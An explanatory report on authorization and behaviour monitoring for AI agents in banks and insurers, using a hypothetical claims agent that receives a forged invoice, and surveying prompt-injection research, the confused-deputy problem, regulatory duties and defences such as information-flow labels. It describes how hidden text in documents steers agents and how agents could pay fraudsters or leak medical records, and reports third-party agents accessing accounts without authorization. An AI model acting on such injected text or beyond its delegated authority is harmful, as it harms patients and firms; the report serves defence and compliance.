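# Runtime authorization and behaviour monitoring for AI agents that act on received data in regulated settings

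## How an agent comes to act on data it has received

Runtime authorization and behaviour monitoring are two kinds of control on AI agents, programs that can pay a bill, place an order or send a file with little or no human help. Runtime authorization determines whether an agent may carry out each action at the moment it attempts it. Behaviour monitoring checks for signs that an agent has strayed from its approved pattern or that somebody has changed it without permission. Both matter most in banks, hospitals and insurers, where agents handle money and confidential records, the firm has legal duties over how they are handled, and much of what the agents read comes from outsiders.

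An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. An artifact is any file, message, record or tool result that reaches the agent from outside and that it may act on. The model by itself only produces text, so to affect anything else it has to produce a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, such as "pay this account" or "read this record". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, defines a tool invocation as any request from a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute, send or act on information. Reading belongs in that definition because an agent has to open a record before it can leak it.

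### One invoice, from arrival to payment

A hypothetical health insurer uses an agent to settle hospital claims. The agent can read claims and medical records, pay providers and send email. It is allowed to pay up to £2,000 per invoice and £10,000 a day without approval. It receives a hospital invoice for £1,450 that gives new bank details and includes a request to send the patient's full record to an email address. The invoice may be genuine, since hospitals do change banks, but it may also be a forgery or a real invoice that somebody altered in transit.

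The insurer's software saves the attachment and extracts its text. The program that runs the agent, known as the host, gives the model this text, together with the insurer's standing instructions, the claim file and a description of each tool. The model then produces a tool call to pay £1,450 to the account on the invoice. The host forwards the call to the payment system with a credential, a token which shows that the request comes from the insurer's agent. The payment system moves the money and returns a confirmation. The host adds the confirmation to the model's input, and the model goes on to its next step, which may be to open the patient's record and email it. The trace is the ordered record of everything the agent received, wrote and did.

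No component has malfunctioned. The amount is under the limit, the credential is valid, and the insurer supplied every tool the agent used. A fraudster could send six such invoices in a day, totalling £8,700, and stay within both limits. The email has no such limit, and nobody can undo the disclosure once a stranger has read a medical record.

### Why the model takes data for instructions

A document can change an agent's task without the people who handle the document noticing. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking for complete worked answers. The page showed five questions, but one version of the file also contained a sixth that human readers couldn't see and that software would extract with the rest of the text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but still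 solved the sixth problem correctly. Others have used the trick with worse intentions. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that an American litigant hid orders to any AI in tiny white type in a court filing.

Text of this kind is a prompt injection when the model treats it as an instruction even though its author has no authority to give one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasted this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as a name on a web form. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed value separately, so that the database can never execute the value. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next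 token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Developers try to signal the difference by wrapping each stretch of text in markers that give its role: the operator's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning, or the result of a tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models rely on these markers to identify the role of a text. They put identical passages in different markers and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise the marker from the model's internal activity. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. Style outweighed the markers: passages in the style of the model's reasoning scored 85% as "own reasoning" under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's words. The same measure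 also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes showed least confusion about the source to 70% where they showed most. An agent may therefore treat a line on an invoice as a claims manager's instruction if it is written like one.

Researchers can also measure this weakness from a model's outputs. *ASIDE* (2025) uses a test that places an unrelated instruction in either the part of the input meant for instructions or the part meant for data, and compares the outputs over 9,160 pairs. A model scores well if it carries out the instruction in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. Both conditions are needed because a model that ignored every instruction would avoid this weakness but be of no use to an insurer.

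*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempted attacks on 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In September 2026 Anthropic described another model, Mythos 5.1, as its most robust to date on an external benchmark for such attacks.

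These are large gains, but the success rate per attempt is a poor guide for a firm that pays strangers, because the attacker chooses how many attempts to make. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers learn from their failures.

The new bank details on the £1,450 invoice are data in the place where an invoice normally carries them, and need not include an injected instruction. A model told to pay valid invoices could therefore send the money to the wrong account even if it separated instructions from data perfectly.

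### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy named this kind of failure in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the company lost its billing information.

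Hardy could find no faulty line of code, because the code that wrote the output had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its licence. The problem was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user and authority of its own, and could not state which it was using for a given file. Adding rules about file names made the problem worse, and by Hardy's last count the conditions for opening a file needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a thing and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

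The insurer's agent is in the same position as the compiler. Whoever wrote the invoice cannot draw on the insurer's account or open its medical records, but the agent can do both. The writer only has to supply an account number and an email address, much as the Tymshare user supplied a file name. Surapani and colleagues point out that the deputy's choices now depend on its prompt and on chance, that the authority behind those choices is now spread across several people and programs, and that the hostile request now arrives as content inside a document.

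David C concludes, more harshly, that a classical confused deputy can be repaired but a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers can only reduce the risk and the damage. The post recommends safeguards outside the model that follow fixed rules. It also passes on the principle that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This is good advice for an agent that summarises strangers' emails, but taken literally it would stop the claims agent from working, because hospitals have no right to make payments from the insurer's account.

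*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the distinction that received information may influence a decision without granting authority for it. For example, an insurer's claims agent might receive a hospital invoice that includes new bank details and a request about the patient's record. The hospital is the proper source for what it charged. The invoice is also some evidence that the hospital has changed banks, though someone other than the sender ought to confirm the change. The authority to grant or refuse the request about the patient's record has to come from outside the invoice.

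### Whose authority counts

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority counts when deciding whether to allow an action. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals around an agent in five layers, numbered 0 to 4. The right-hand column applies the layers to the insurer.

| Layer | What it covers | In the insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Human users and data subjects | People whose request, data or consent starts or limits the work | The claims handler; the patient |
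| 1. Operator | The organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and provides its credentials | The insurer |
| 2. Orchestrator agent | The main model, which plans the task and selects tools | The claims agent |
| 3. Sub-agents | Helpers to which the main agent gives part of the task | A helper that prepares payments, if the insurer uses one |
| 4. Tool endpoints | The systems that execute a call | The claims database, the payment system, the mail system |

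Authority should start with the people in layer 0 and narrow as it passes down to the agent. The agent's delegated authority is the part that reaches it for a task, together with its limits. Zhou and Zhang distinguish several terms that people tend to confuse. A permission is a single allowed operation, such as paying a registered provider. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under conditions, such as the insurer's two payment limits. An approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive operation or a wider grant. An agent does not gain any of these just by having a tool. For example, having an email tool does not establish which records the agent may send to whom.

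The hospital is not in any of the five layers, but its words enter through layer 4 because the mail system is both something the agent acts on and a source of text that strangers wrote. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps, one of who passed authority to whom and one of where each piece of content came from and where it can go. A sound decision uses both. The authority map shows that the agent may pay hospitals, and the content map shows that this account number came only from the invoice.

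Their example shows what happens when a system loses track of this. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only reading. One message, sent by a stranger, contains a request for payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It has identified the caller correctly, but it cannot detect that the stranger's message prompted the call.

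### Authentication, authorization and monitoring

The payment service in that example performed authentication, which establishes who is making a request. Authorization is the separate decision about whether that party may do a particular thing. The insurer's mail system might correctly confirm that the invoice came from the hospital's mailbox, even if a criminal had taken the mailbox over. Even if the hospital wrote the whole invoice, that alone would not authorize it to receive the patient's full record at an address of its choosing.

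Monitoring tracks what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. This usually means comparing the trace with a baseline, which is the agent's measured normal behaviour. The purpose is to establish behavioural integrity, meaning that the agent is still the approved agent and still acts within its approved pattern.

A firm might simply record everything and deal with trouble afterwards. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder compared this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but the damage will show. That helps when the owner can act on the discovery, as a general can replace a plan that the enemy has seen. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that the approach would carry over to computers, where a clever attacker can erase the signs. Even if the insurer discovered the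 harm, it could repair only some of it. It might persuade a bank to return £1,450, but it could not undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to a stranger.

Monitoring is more promising as a way to catch an attack before it does harm. David C observes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early. For example, three refused payments to unknown accounts in one morning would be a useful warning. This kind of monitoring depends on a control that blocks tool calls, since without one there are no refusals to count.

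### Where the check has to stand

Such a control has two parts. The decision point tests the proposed action against a policy, meaning written rules that a machine can check. The enforcement point can stop the action, and without it the decision is only advisory. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards institute, adds a policy information point, which supplies the facts needed for the decision. For the invoice, this could be the insurer's register of hospital bank accounts.

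The arrangement goes back to a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, described a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks a list of authorized uses whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program. Anderson required that the mechanism be tamperproof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough to analyze and test completely. The study then assessed a commercial operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, against these requirements. Most of GCOS ran with memory checks suspended, and its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

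Anderson's second requirement became the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder put as "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It is easy to break without noticing. If the insurer checks every call to the payment tool but lets the agent email the finance department freely, the agent can ask a clerk to make the transfer, and the money leaves unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted refusal to be the default, with rules that say when to permit. A mistake in such rules tends to block legitimate work, which somebody soon complains about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through, perhaps unseen. Similarly, a control that fails closed refuses whenever it cannot complete the check. The drawback is the false block, a legitimate action that the control refuses or delays, such as an honest hospital's payment while the register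 is offline.

A simpler option is to tell the agent in its standing instructions never to pay an account that is not in the register. This helps somewhat. Surapani and colleagues accept that training models to rank instructions by source makes them propose fewer unauthorized actions, and they treat the model as a first filter. But they deny that a prompt can be an enforcement point, because a model follows it only with some probability, nobody can verify it against every hostile input, and it leaves no evidence that anyone applied a policy. A rule in the prompt also fails Anderson's requirements, because it sits in the same stream of text as the invoice, which can weaken its effect, nothing forces the model to apply it before each payment, and the model is vastly larger than GCOS. A few lines of ordinary code that compare two account numbers give the same answer however persuasive the invoice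 is. This check relies on the register, however, so it fails if a clerk updates the register from the same invoice.

A reference monitor in the right place is still only as good as its rules. Anderson pictured the rules as a grid, with the parties that act down one side and the things they act on along the top. In the insurer's grid the claims agent has a "yes" against the payment system, and the £1,450 would go out. The policy has to take in more than the identity of the agent. Seven controls bear on the invoice, and most of them work by bringing in some of what the grid leaves out:

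- Provenance labels, tags that state where a value came from and what it may be used for, can keep the invoice's account number from becoming a payment destination on the sender's word alone.
- A check on each tool call compares the payee, the account and the amount with the insurer's policy before the payment takes effect.
- Rules that depend on earlier actions can refuse an email to an outside address once the agent has opened a medical record.
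- Credentials limited to the task let the agent pay this provider for this claim, for a short time, and do nothing else.
- Integrity checks and signed records show whether the agent now running is the one the insurer approved, and preserve proof of what it did.
- Behaviour monitoring compares the trace with the baseline and can flag a run of payments to new accounts even when each is within the limits.
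- Human approval holds the payment or the email until a person has decided, which costs staff time and delays honest hospitals too.

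## What regulators require of firms that let agents act

Most of the rules that apply to the insurer's agent are older than AI agents and do not mention them. They apply to an activity, such as paying a claim or disclosing a medical record, and bind the firm whether a clerk or a program performs it. For a running system, some rules require the firm to prevent an action, while others require it to keep records, monitor the system over time, or ensure that a person can intervene. A firm can fully comply with a record-keeping rule even if its agent pays a forged claim.

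The insurer settles claims in pounds, so its regulators are British. American and European rules are still relevant to it because some specify more exactly what a control must do, and because many insurers and banks operate in all three places.

### Prevention before the order leaves: the Market Access Rule

In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule. Some stockbrokers had been letting clients' trading programs send unchecked orders to an exchange under the broker's name. Before the broker had seen the orders, a faulty program could run up losses that the broker had to cover.

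The rule applies to any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system. The broker must have controls "reasonably designed" to do the following before an order enters the market:

- refuse orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- refuse orders that look mistaken, because the price or size is out of bounds or because they seem to repeat earlier orders;
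- refuse orders that break a legal requirement that applies before entry, or that concern securities the customer may not trade;
- admit only the people and accounts that the broker has approved.

The broker must also immediately send its surveillance staff reports of completed trades, review the controls at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify them. The controls must stay under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for some checks that another registered broker performs. The broker therefore cannot rely on a client's assurance that the client's software checks every order.

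The rule is close to a legal version of Anderson's reference monitor. It places a check between the program that proposes an order and the exchange that executes it, and the party responsible for the order owns the check. The rule applies in the same way whether a person, a conventional algorithm or a language model composed the order.

The insurer's two payment limits resemble the first two items, and a check for duplicates would catch an invoice the insurer had already paid. But none of these would stop the £1,450 payment, because the rule mainly covers who is trading, what and how much, not what prompted the order. A trading agent that bought shares because of a forged press release would pass the same checks if the order were a normal size.

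### Knight Capital and 97 unread emails

The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, which handled roughly a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost control of its order router. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

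When the market opened on 1 August 2012, the eighth server received orders with the switch on and began to run Power Peg, a function that filled a customer's large order by sending out a stream of smaller ones. Power Peg should have stopped once it had bought or sold enough, but Knight had moved the code that tracked the total, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It eventually lost over $460 million.

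Between about 8:01 and the opening of trading at 9:30, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the router and reported the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Another tool displayed the positions the firm was building up, but it raised no automatic alarm, so somebody had to be watching it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop an order.

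When people stepped in, they made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule.

Knight had monitoring, records and staff with the power to intervene, but it lacked an enforcement point tied to the limit. The case involved no attacker and no language model, so it is weak evidence about deception, but it is good evidence about speed. A warning protects a firm only if somebody can read it, understand it and choose the right response before the damage is done, and a program can act faster than that.

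### Prevention before a disclosure: HIPAA

American health law sets a comparable limit on information. The privacy rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, requires hospitals, health insurers and others it covers to make reasonable efforts to limit the medical information they use, disclose or request to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose. An insurer may write a standard protocol for routine disclosures, but must review other disclosures individually against written criteria. It may not send out an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify the need for all of it. The UK's data protection law has a similar principle, called data minimisation.

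If the claims insurer were American, it could turn much of this into policy that a machine can check. For example, the policy might let a query about a bill release only the date and code of a procedure. The insurer doesn't need to send anyone the patient's full record to settle a £1,450 invoice, so the policy would block the invoice's request for it.

A forger could exploit two gaps in the minimum necessary standard. The standard does not apply when a healthcare provider requests information to treat a patient, so the forger might add that the record is "needed for treatment". An insurer may also assume, where reasonable, that a request from another organisation covered by HIPAA is for the minimum necessary. In both cases, much depends on a separate duty in the same rule to verify who is asking, and on what authority, if the insurer does not already know. A check that only measures how much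 data the agent is sending would not verify either.

HIPAA's security rule also requires recording and examining activity in systems that hold electronic health information. These records would help the insurer find out which health records had leaked and whom to notify, but only after the insurer had failed to limit the disclosure.

### What the FCA expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British financial firms treat their customers, has no separate rulebook for AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists the rules that already apply, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid foreseeable harm to retail customers, and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI*, published on 24 November 2026, explains how it expects firms to apply these rules to agents.

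The expectation most relevant to a running agent is that a firm should be able to show it understands how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). The firm stays responsible even if it bought the system from a supplier. Senior managers answer for the models in their own area, according to *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026). The supplier may also need FCA authorization if its agent moves money or arranges borrowing rather than only giving information.

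This requires the firm to control the risk in real time but lets it choose how. The insurer could try to comply by blocking payments to unregistered accounts or holding them for a clerk. A firm that only logged its payments would struggle to explain how it managed the risk in real time.

The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents. A firm has to work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent orders, and who would be liable for them. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) describes separate guidance for consumers, which includes two ways to authorise an agent. The customer can approve each transaction, or set limits and let the agent act within them. The insurer has chosen to set limits for its own agent, and the forged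 invoice shows the weakness of limits that cover only amounts.

The Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance published by the FCA, predicts that the second arrangement will spread. According to a summary by the law firm TLT, by 2030 people will progressively move from performing tasks to setting boundaries, granting permissions and overseeing what agents produce. If so, a firm's staff will use much of their judgment to write the limits, and less to review individual payments.

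The FCA published more detailed guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October and revised it on 1 December. It collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision and testing programmes. In an analysis carried by LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises companies to compare each use of AI with the examples and to have their evidence ready. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the FCA uses the examples to warn against depending too heavily on AI suppliers. By 30 November, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA was also stressing that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

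David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the examples in the guidance shed little light on what the regulator expects. The complaint seems fair if a firm wants to know which payments it must hold and for how long. But firms still can't safely ignore the guidance. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement to follow.

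Separate FCA work on how firms use advanced AI in cyber defence comes closer to naming controls. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) lists guardrails from that work, including restricting what a model may do, having a person approve the riskier actions, and limiting which confidential data and critical systems the model can reach. These are examples from cyber defence, not rules for insurance claims, but an insurer that had none of them would find that hard to justify to its supervisor.

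### FINRA and the rules on bank models

American brokers answer to FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as well as to the SEC. FINRA's latest annual oversight report, published on 9 December 2025, has a new section on generative AI that covers agents. It warns that an agent may act without human approval, go beyond the authority its user intended, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached a result. FINRA asks firms to consider where a person should review the agent's work, how to track its actions and decisions, how to monitor the systems and data it accesses, and which guardrails should restrict it. These questions touch on all four kinds of duty, but the report creates no new legal requirements.

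Firms that let agents act are bound by older rules. FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to supervise its business, and SEC Rule 17a-4 requires it to preserve records either in a form that nobody can overwrite or with an audit trail of every change. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) turns duties like these into questions about a single run of an agent: whether it acted under an approved authority and stayed on the approved path, whether an action that the system refused really had no effect, and whether the records are complete and allow someone to reconstruct the whole chain.

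The question about refusals is easy to overlook. The insurer's log could accurately show "payment denied" even though the agent sent the money through a second route to the bank. Rhodes and Kang work for the company AlphaBitCore and propose their own architecture, so they have an interest in reading the rules as a specification. FINRA does not ask for a replayable run or a signature on every event, but an examiner could still reasonably ask a firm most of these questions.

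Banks also practise model-risk management for the mathematical models they use to price loans or detect fraud. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, American regulators told banks to keep an inventory of models, have independent staff validate them, and monitor their performance in use. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, which an agent that pays an invoice never fitted well. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. American banks can therefore no longer use model-risk guidance as the regulators' standard for their agents, though they still have a general duty to operate safely and soundly.

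In Britain, by contrast, the Bank of England's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, includes qualitative outputs as well as numbers, and UK regulators treat it as applying to AI. It covers only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, so it does not cover the claims insurer.

Model-risk management falls mainly under the duty to watch over time. Validation before launch would not stop the £1,450 payment, since the agent could behave exactly as the validators found and still accept the invoice as genuine. An agent can also change a great deal after launch while its underlying model stays the same, because somebody has edited its instructions or connected a new tool. In Daly (2026), *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional body for auditors and security staff, recommends that such changes,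 or a wider mandate for the agent, trigger a reassessment of the controls in proportion to the risk. The US Food and Drug Administration already applies a formal version of this idea to medical devices by agreeing to planned software changes in advance.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Four of its articles matter most for an agent in use.

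Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, including events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to spot anomalies, disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. Article 15 requires resilience against faults and against outsiders who try to alter the system's behaviour. It covers inputs designed to make a model err, which could reasonably include an invoice containing a prompt injection.

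These three articles set requirements for the system that the provider, the company responsible for developing it, must build into it. Article 26 binds the deployer, the firm that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Banks and insurers can meet the duty to monitor through the governance arrangements that financial law already requires.

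The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. On that timetable, firms with Annex III systems have about a year left to prepare.

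Many agents in regulated firms will fall outside the high-risk category. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but it does not list paying a hospital's invoice. Articles 12, 14, 15 and 26 would therefore probably not apply to the claims agent even if the insurer operated in the EU, although they would apply to an agent that set premiums. High risk here refers to the effect on people's health, safety and rights, and has little to do with how easily a stranger can misdirect a payment.

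### Does Article 14 require oversight of each action?

*Article 14 at runtime* (2026) argues for a stricter reading of Article 14, under which firms must show evidence of oversight for each action and not only for each model. It was posted on the European Commission's Futurium forum and does not represent the Commission's position. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call might pass a safety review by itself, but together they could amount to theft followed by the destruction of evidence. The post concludes that every consequential action needs a recorded decision, with a reason, to permit it, deny it or send it to a person. It also proposes a measure of how uncertain the risk score is and a log that reveals tampering.

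The text of the Act supports part of this. Article 14 applies while the system is in use, so approving a model before launch and then leaving it alone cannot be enough. A power to override an output "in any particular situation" is also of little use if the overseer cannot see particular outputs. The argument is strongest for irreversible actions. An overseer cannot unsend an emailed medical record, so a power to intervene helps there only if something holds the email before it goes out.

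The following is an interpretation of the EU AI Act. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, by means proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It does not require a person, or even a program, to decide on every action. Where the legislators wanted individual results confirmed, they said so explicitly. Under Article 14(5), a deployer of certain biometric systems may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions. Article 12 also specifies in detail what the logs of those systems must contain, but leaves the contents of other systems' logs much more open. These special provisions would be hard to explain if there were a general duty to document each action.

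Article 14 sets design requirements for providers, but the post describes it as an obligation on deployers, who would have to justify their controls to a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. The Act lets providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit and insurance, assess their own conformity without a notified body. The post does acknowledge that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

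In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that people should first ask why anyone gave one agent all three permissions. He says regulators do not supervise banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes, and that a supervisory tool nobody can inspect only moves the opacity elsewhere. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and points readers to the open-source tool Vaara, replies that banks do score every transaction and pass a small fraction to people. He argues that nobody outside the firm can test its account of why the permissions were safe without evidence from each action.

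Wehrung and Sirkkavaara are both right, but about different duties. Wehrung's question is about delegated authority, and a firm should answer it before the agent starts. Sirkkavaara describes a good way to produce evidence, and an insurer that could show a reason for each payment would be in a strong position with any examiner. But it would be wrong to tell the insurer's board that the AI Act already requires such a record.

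### Banks that keep outside agents out

A firm can also address the problem by refusing agents access. Daly reports that by late October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had each restricted or completely blocked access by third-party agents, but does not say which banks did which. The banks acted after reports that agents had accessed customers' accounts without authorization. They said they had difficulty distinguishing actions a customer had authorized from those of a rogue agent.

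Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an authentication standards body, thinks it is right to limit or refuse agents' access until they carry verifiable credentials showing their identity and mandate. NIST is also working on the lack of such credentials. In the meantime, the banks are denying access to agents they cannot verify.

This policy is a defensible answer to the FCA's question about whether to accept payments from agents, though the American banks were not answering the FCA. It clearly causes false blocks, since a customer who did ask an agent to pay a bill cannot use that agent. It also depends on recognising agents, and one that logs in with the customer's own password through an ordinary browser may look much like the customer. The policy covers only other people's agents, not a bank's or an insurer's own agent, which already has valid credentials when the forged invoice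 arrives.

### What an examiner could ask to see

The table groups the duties by the control they call for. The last column is an inference from the rules and guidance, because few of them list the evidence in this form.

| Duty | Type of control | Evidence an examiner would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule: refuse orders that exceed limits or look mistaken | Prevent | The limits and who set them; logs of refused orders; proof that no order can go round the check; the chief executive's annual certificate |
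| HIPAA: disclose the minimum necessary and verify who is asking | Prevent | Protocols for routine disclosures; what the agent released for each request; the justification for any full record; how staff verified the requester |
| FCA: understand and control the agent's risks in real time | Prevent, and keep a person able to intervene | A description of the agent's powers and limits; the accountable senior manager's name; results of tests under stress |
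| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: effective human oversight (high-risk systems) | Keep a person able to intervene | Overseers' names, training and authority; a demonstration of the stop function; examples of outputs they overrode |
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26: automatic logs (high-risk systems) | Keep a record | The log for a payment or decision that the examiner picks; proof that the firm keeps logs for at least six months |
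| SEC Rule 17a-4 and FINRA's rules: preserve records and supervise | Keep a record, and watch over time | Records that nobody can overwrite, or an audit trail of changes; written supervisory procedures; signs that staff acted on alerts |
| AI Act, Article 15: resist faults and manipulation (high-risk systems) | Prevent, and watch over time | Results of attacks staged with hostile documents; fixes made afterwards |
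| SS1/23: validate and monitor models (banks within its scope) | Watch over time | The model inventory; independent validation reports; the list of changes that trigger a new review |

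## Stopping received content from granting itself authority

The insurer first has a chance to stop the forged invoice when the file arrives, before any model reads it. The insurer can check who sent the file, whether anybody has altered it, and whether it has the form of an invoice. These checks take few resources and are worth making, but none of them establishes whether the invoice is allowed to determine where the money goes.

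### What checks on arrival establish

A digital signature is a code that a sender computes from a document with a secret key. The insurer can use the matching public key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since, which would expose a real invoice altered in transit. Email has a weaker check called DMARC, which lets the receiving server confirm that a message came from the domain in the sender's address. A format check tests whether the amount is a number, the account number has the right length and the claim exists. If the insurer accepts only fixed fields, a forger also has less room to insert instructions.

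A forged invoice can pass the signature, DMARC and format checks. A criminal who controls the hospital's billing system can sign any invoice, an email from a domain one letter away from the hospital's can pass DMARC, and a fraudster's account number has a valid format like any other. Passing all three checks establishes only the document's origin and form, and does not authorize any request in it.

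The results are more useful when they apply to individual fields. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that a system could trust an authenticated sender address, or a timestamp that outsiders cannot change, more than the body of the same email.

### Filters that look for injected text

A more ambitious check on arrival searches the text for instructions that do not belong there. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. DataFilter, a separately trained model, reads the user's request alongside the incoming data and removes hostile instructions while keeping the rest. Other sanitizers inspect the text repeatedly and rewrite or mask suspicious passages. Lighter methods leave the text in place and are meant to make its untrusted status clearer to the model. Sandwich prompting repeats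 the task after the untrusted content, and spotlighting marks or encodes that content.

These defenses all depend on a model having learned to tell instructions from data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that tests with a fixed set of attacks overstate how well such defenses protect, since attackers who adapt can get past them.

A filter is still worth having if it removes the crude attempts with little effort. But even a perfect filter would not remove the account number from a forged invoice, because the number is not an instruction.

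### Labels that follow a value

Information-flow control tracks where each value came from, regardless of how the text is worded. Dorothy Denning published its mathematical basis in 1976. Microsoft recommends it to agent designers on the assumption that an injection or a model's mistake can cause anything a user's request can. The method has four steps.

**The system should label each value by its source.** An integrity label records how far the system trusts the value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The simplest integrity labels are "trusted" and "untrusted". A more detailed label lists everyone who could have written the value. The confidentiality label can likewise list everyone allowed to read it.

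A value derived from other values takes a combination of their labels, called the join. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. For lists of possible writers, the join is the union, since anyone who wrote part of the input may have shaped the result. For lists of permitted readers, it is the intersection. If the claims team and the patient may read a medical record, and the claims team and the hospital may read the claim file, then only the claims team may read a letter that draws on both. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a language model's input affected its output, so the cautious rule is to join the labels of everything the model read.

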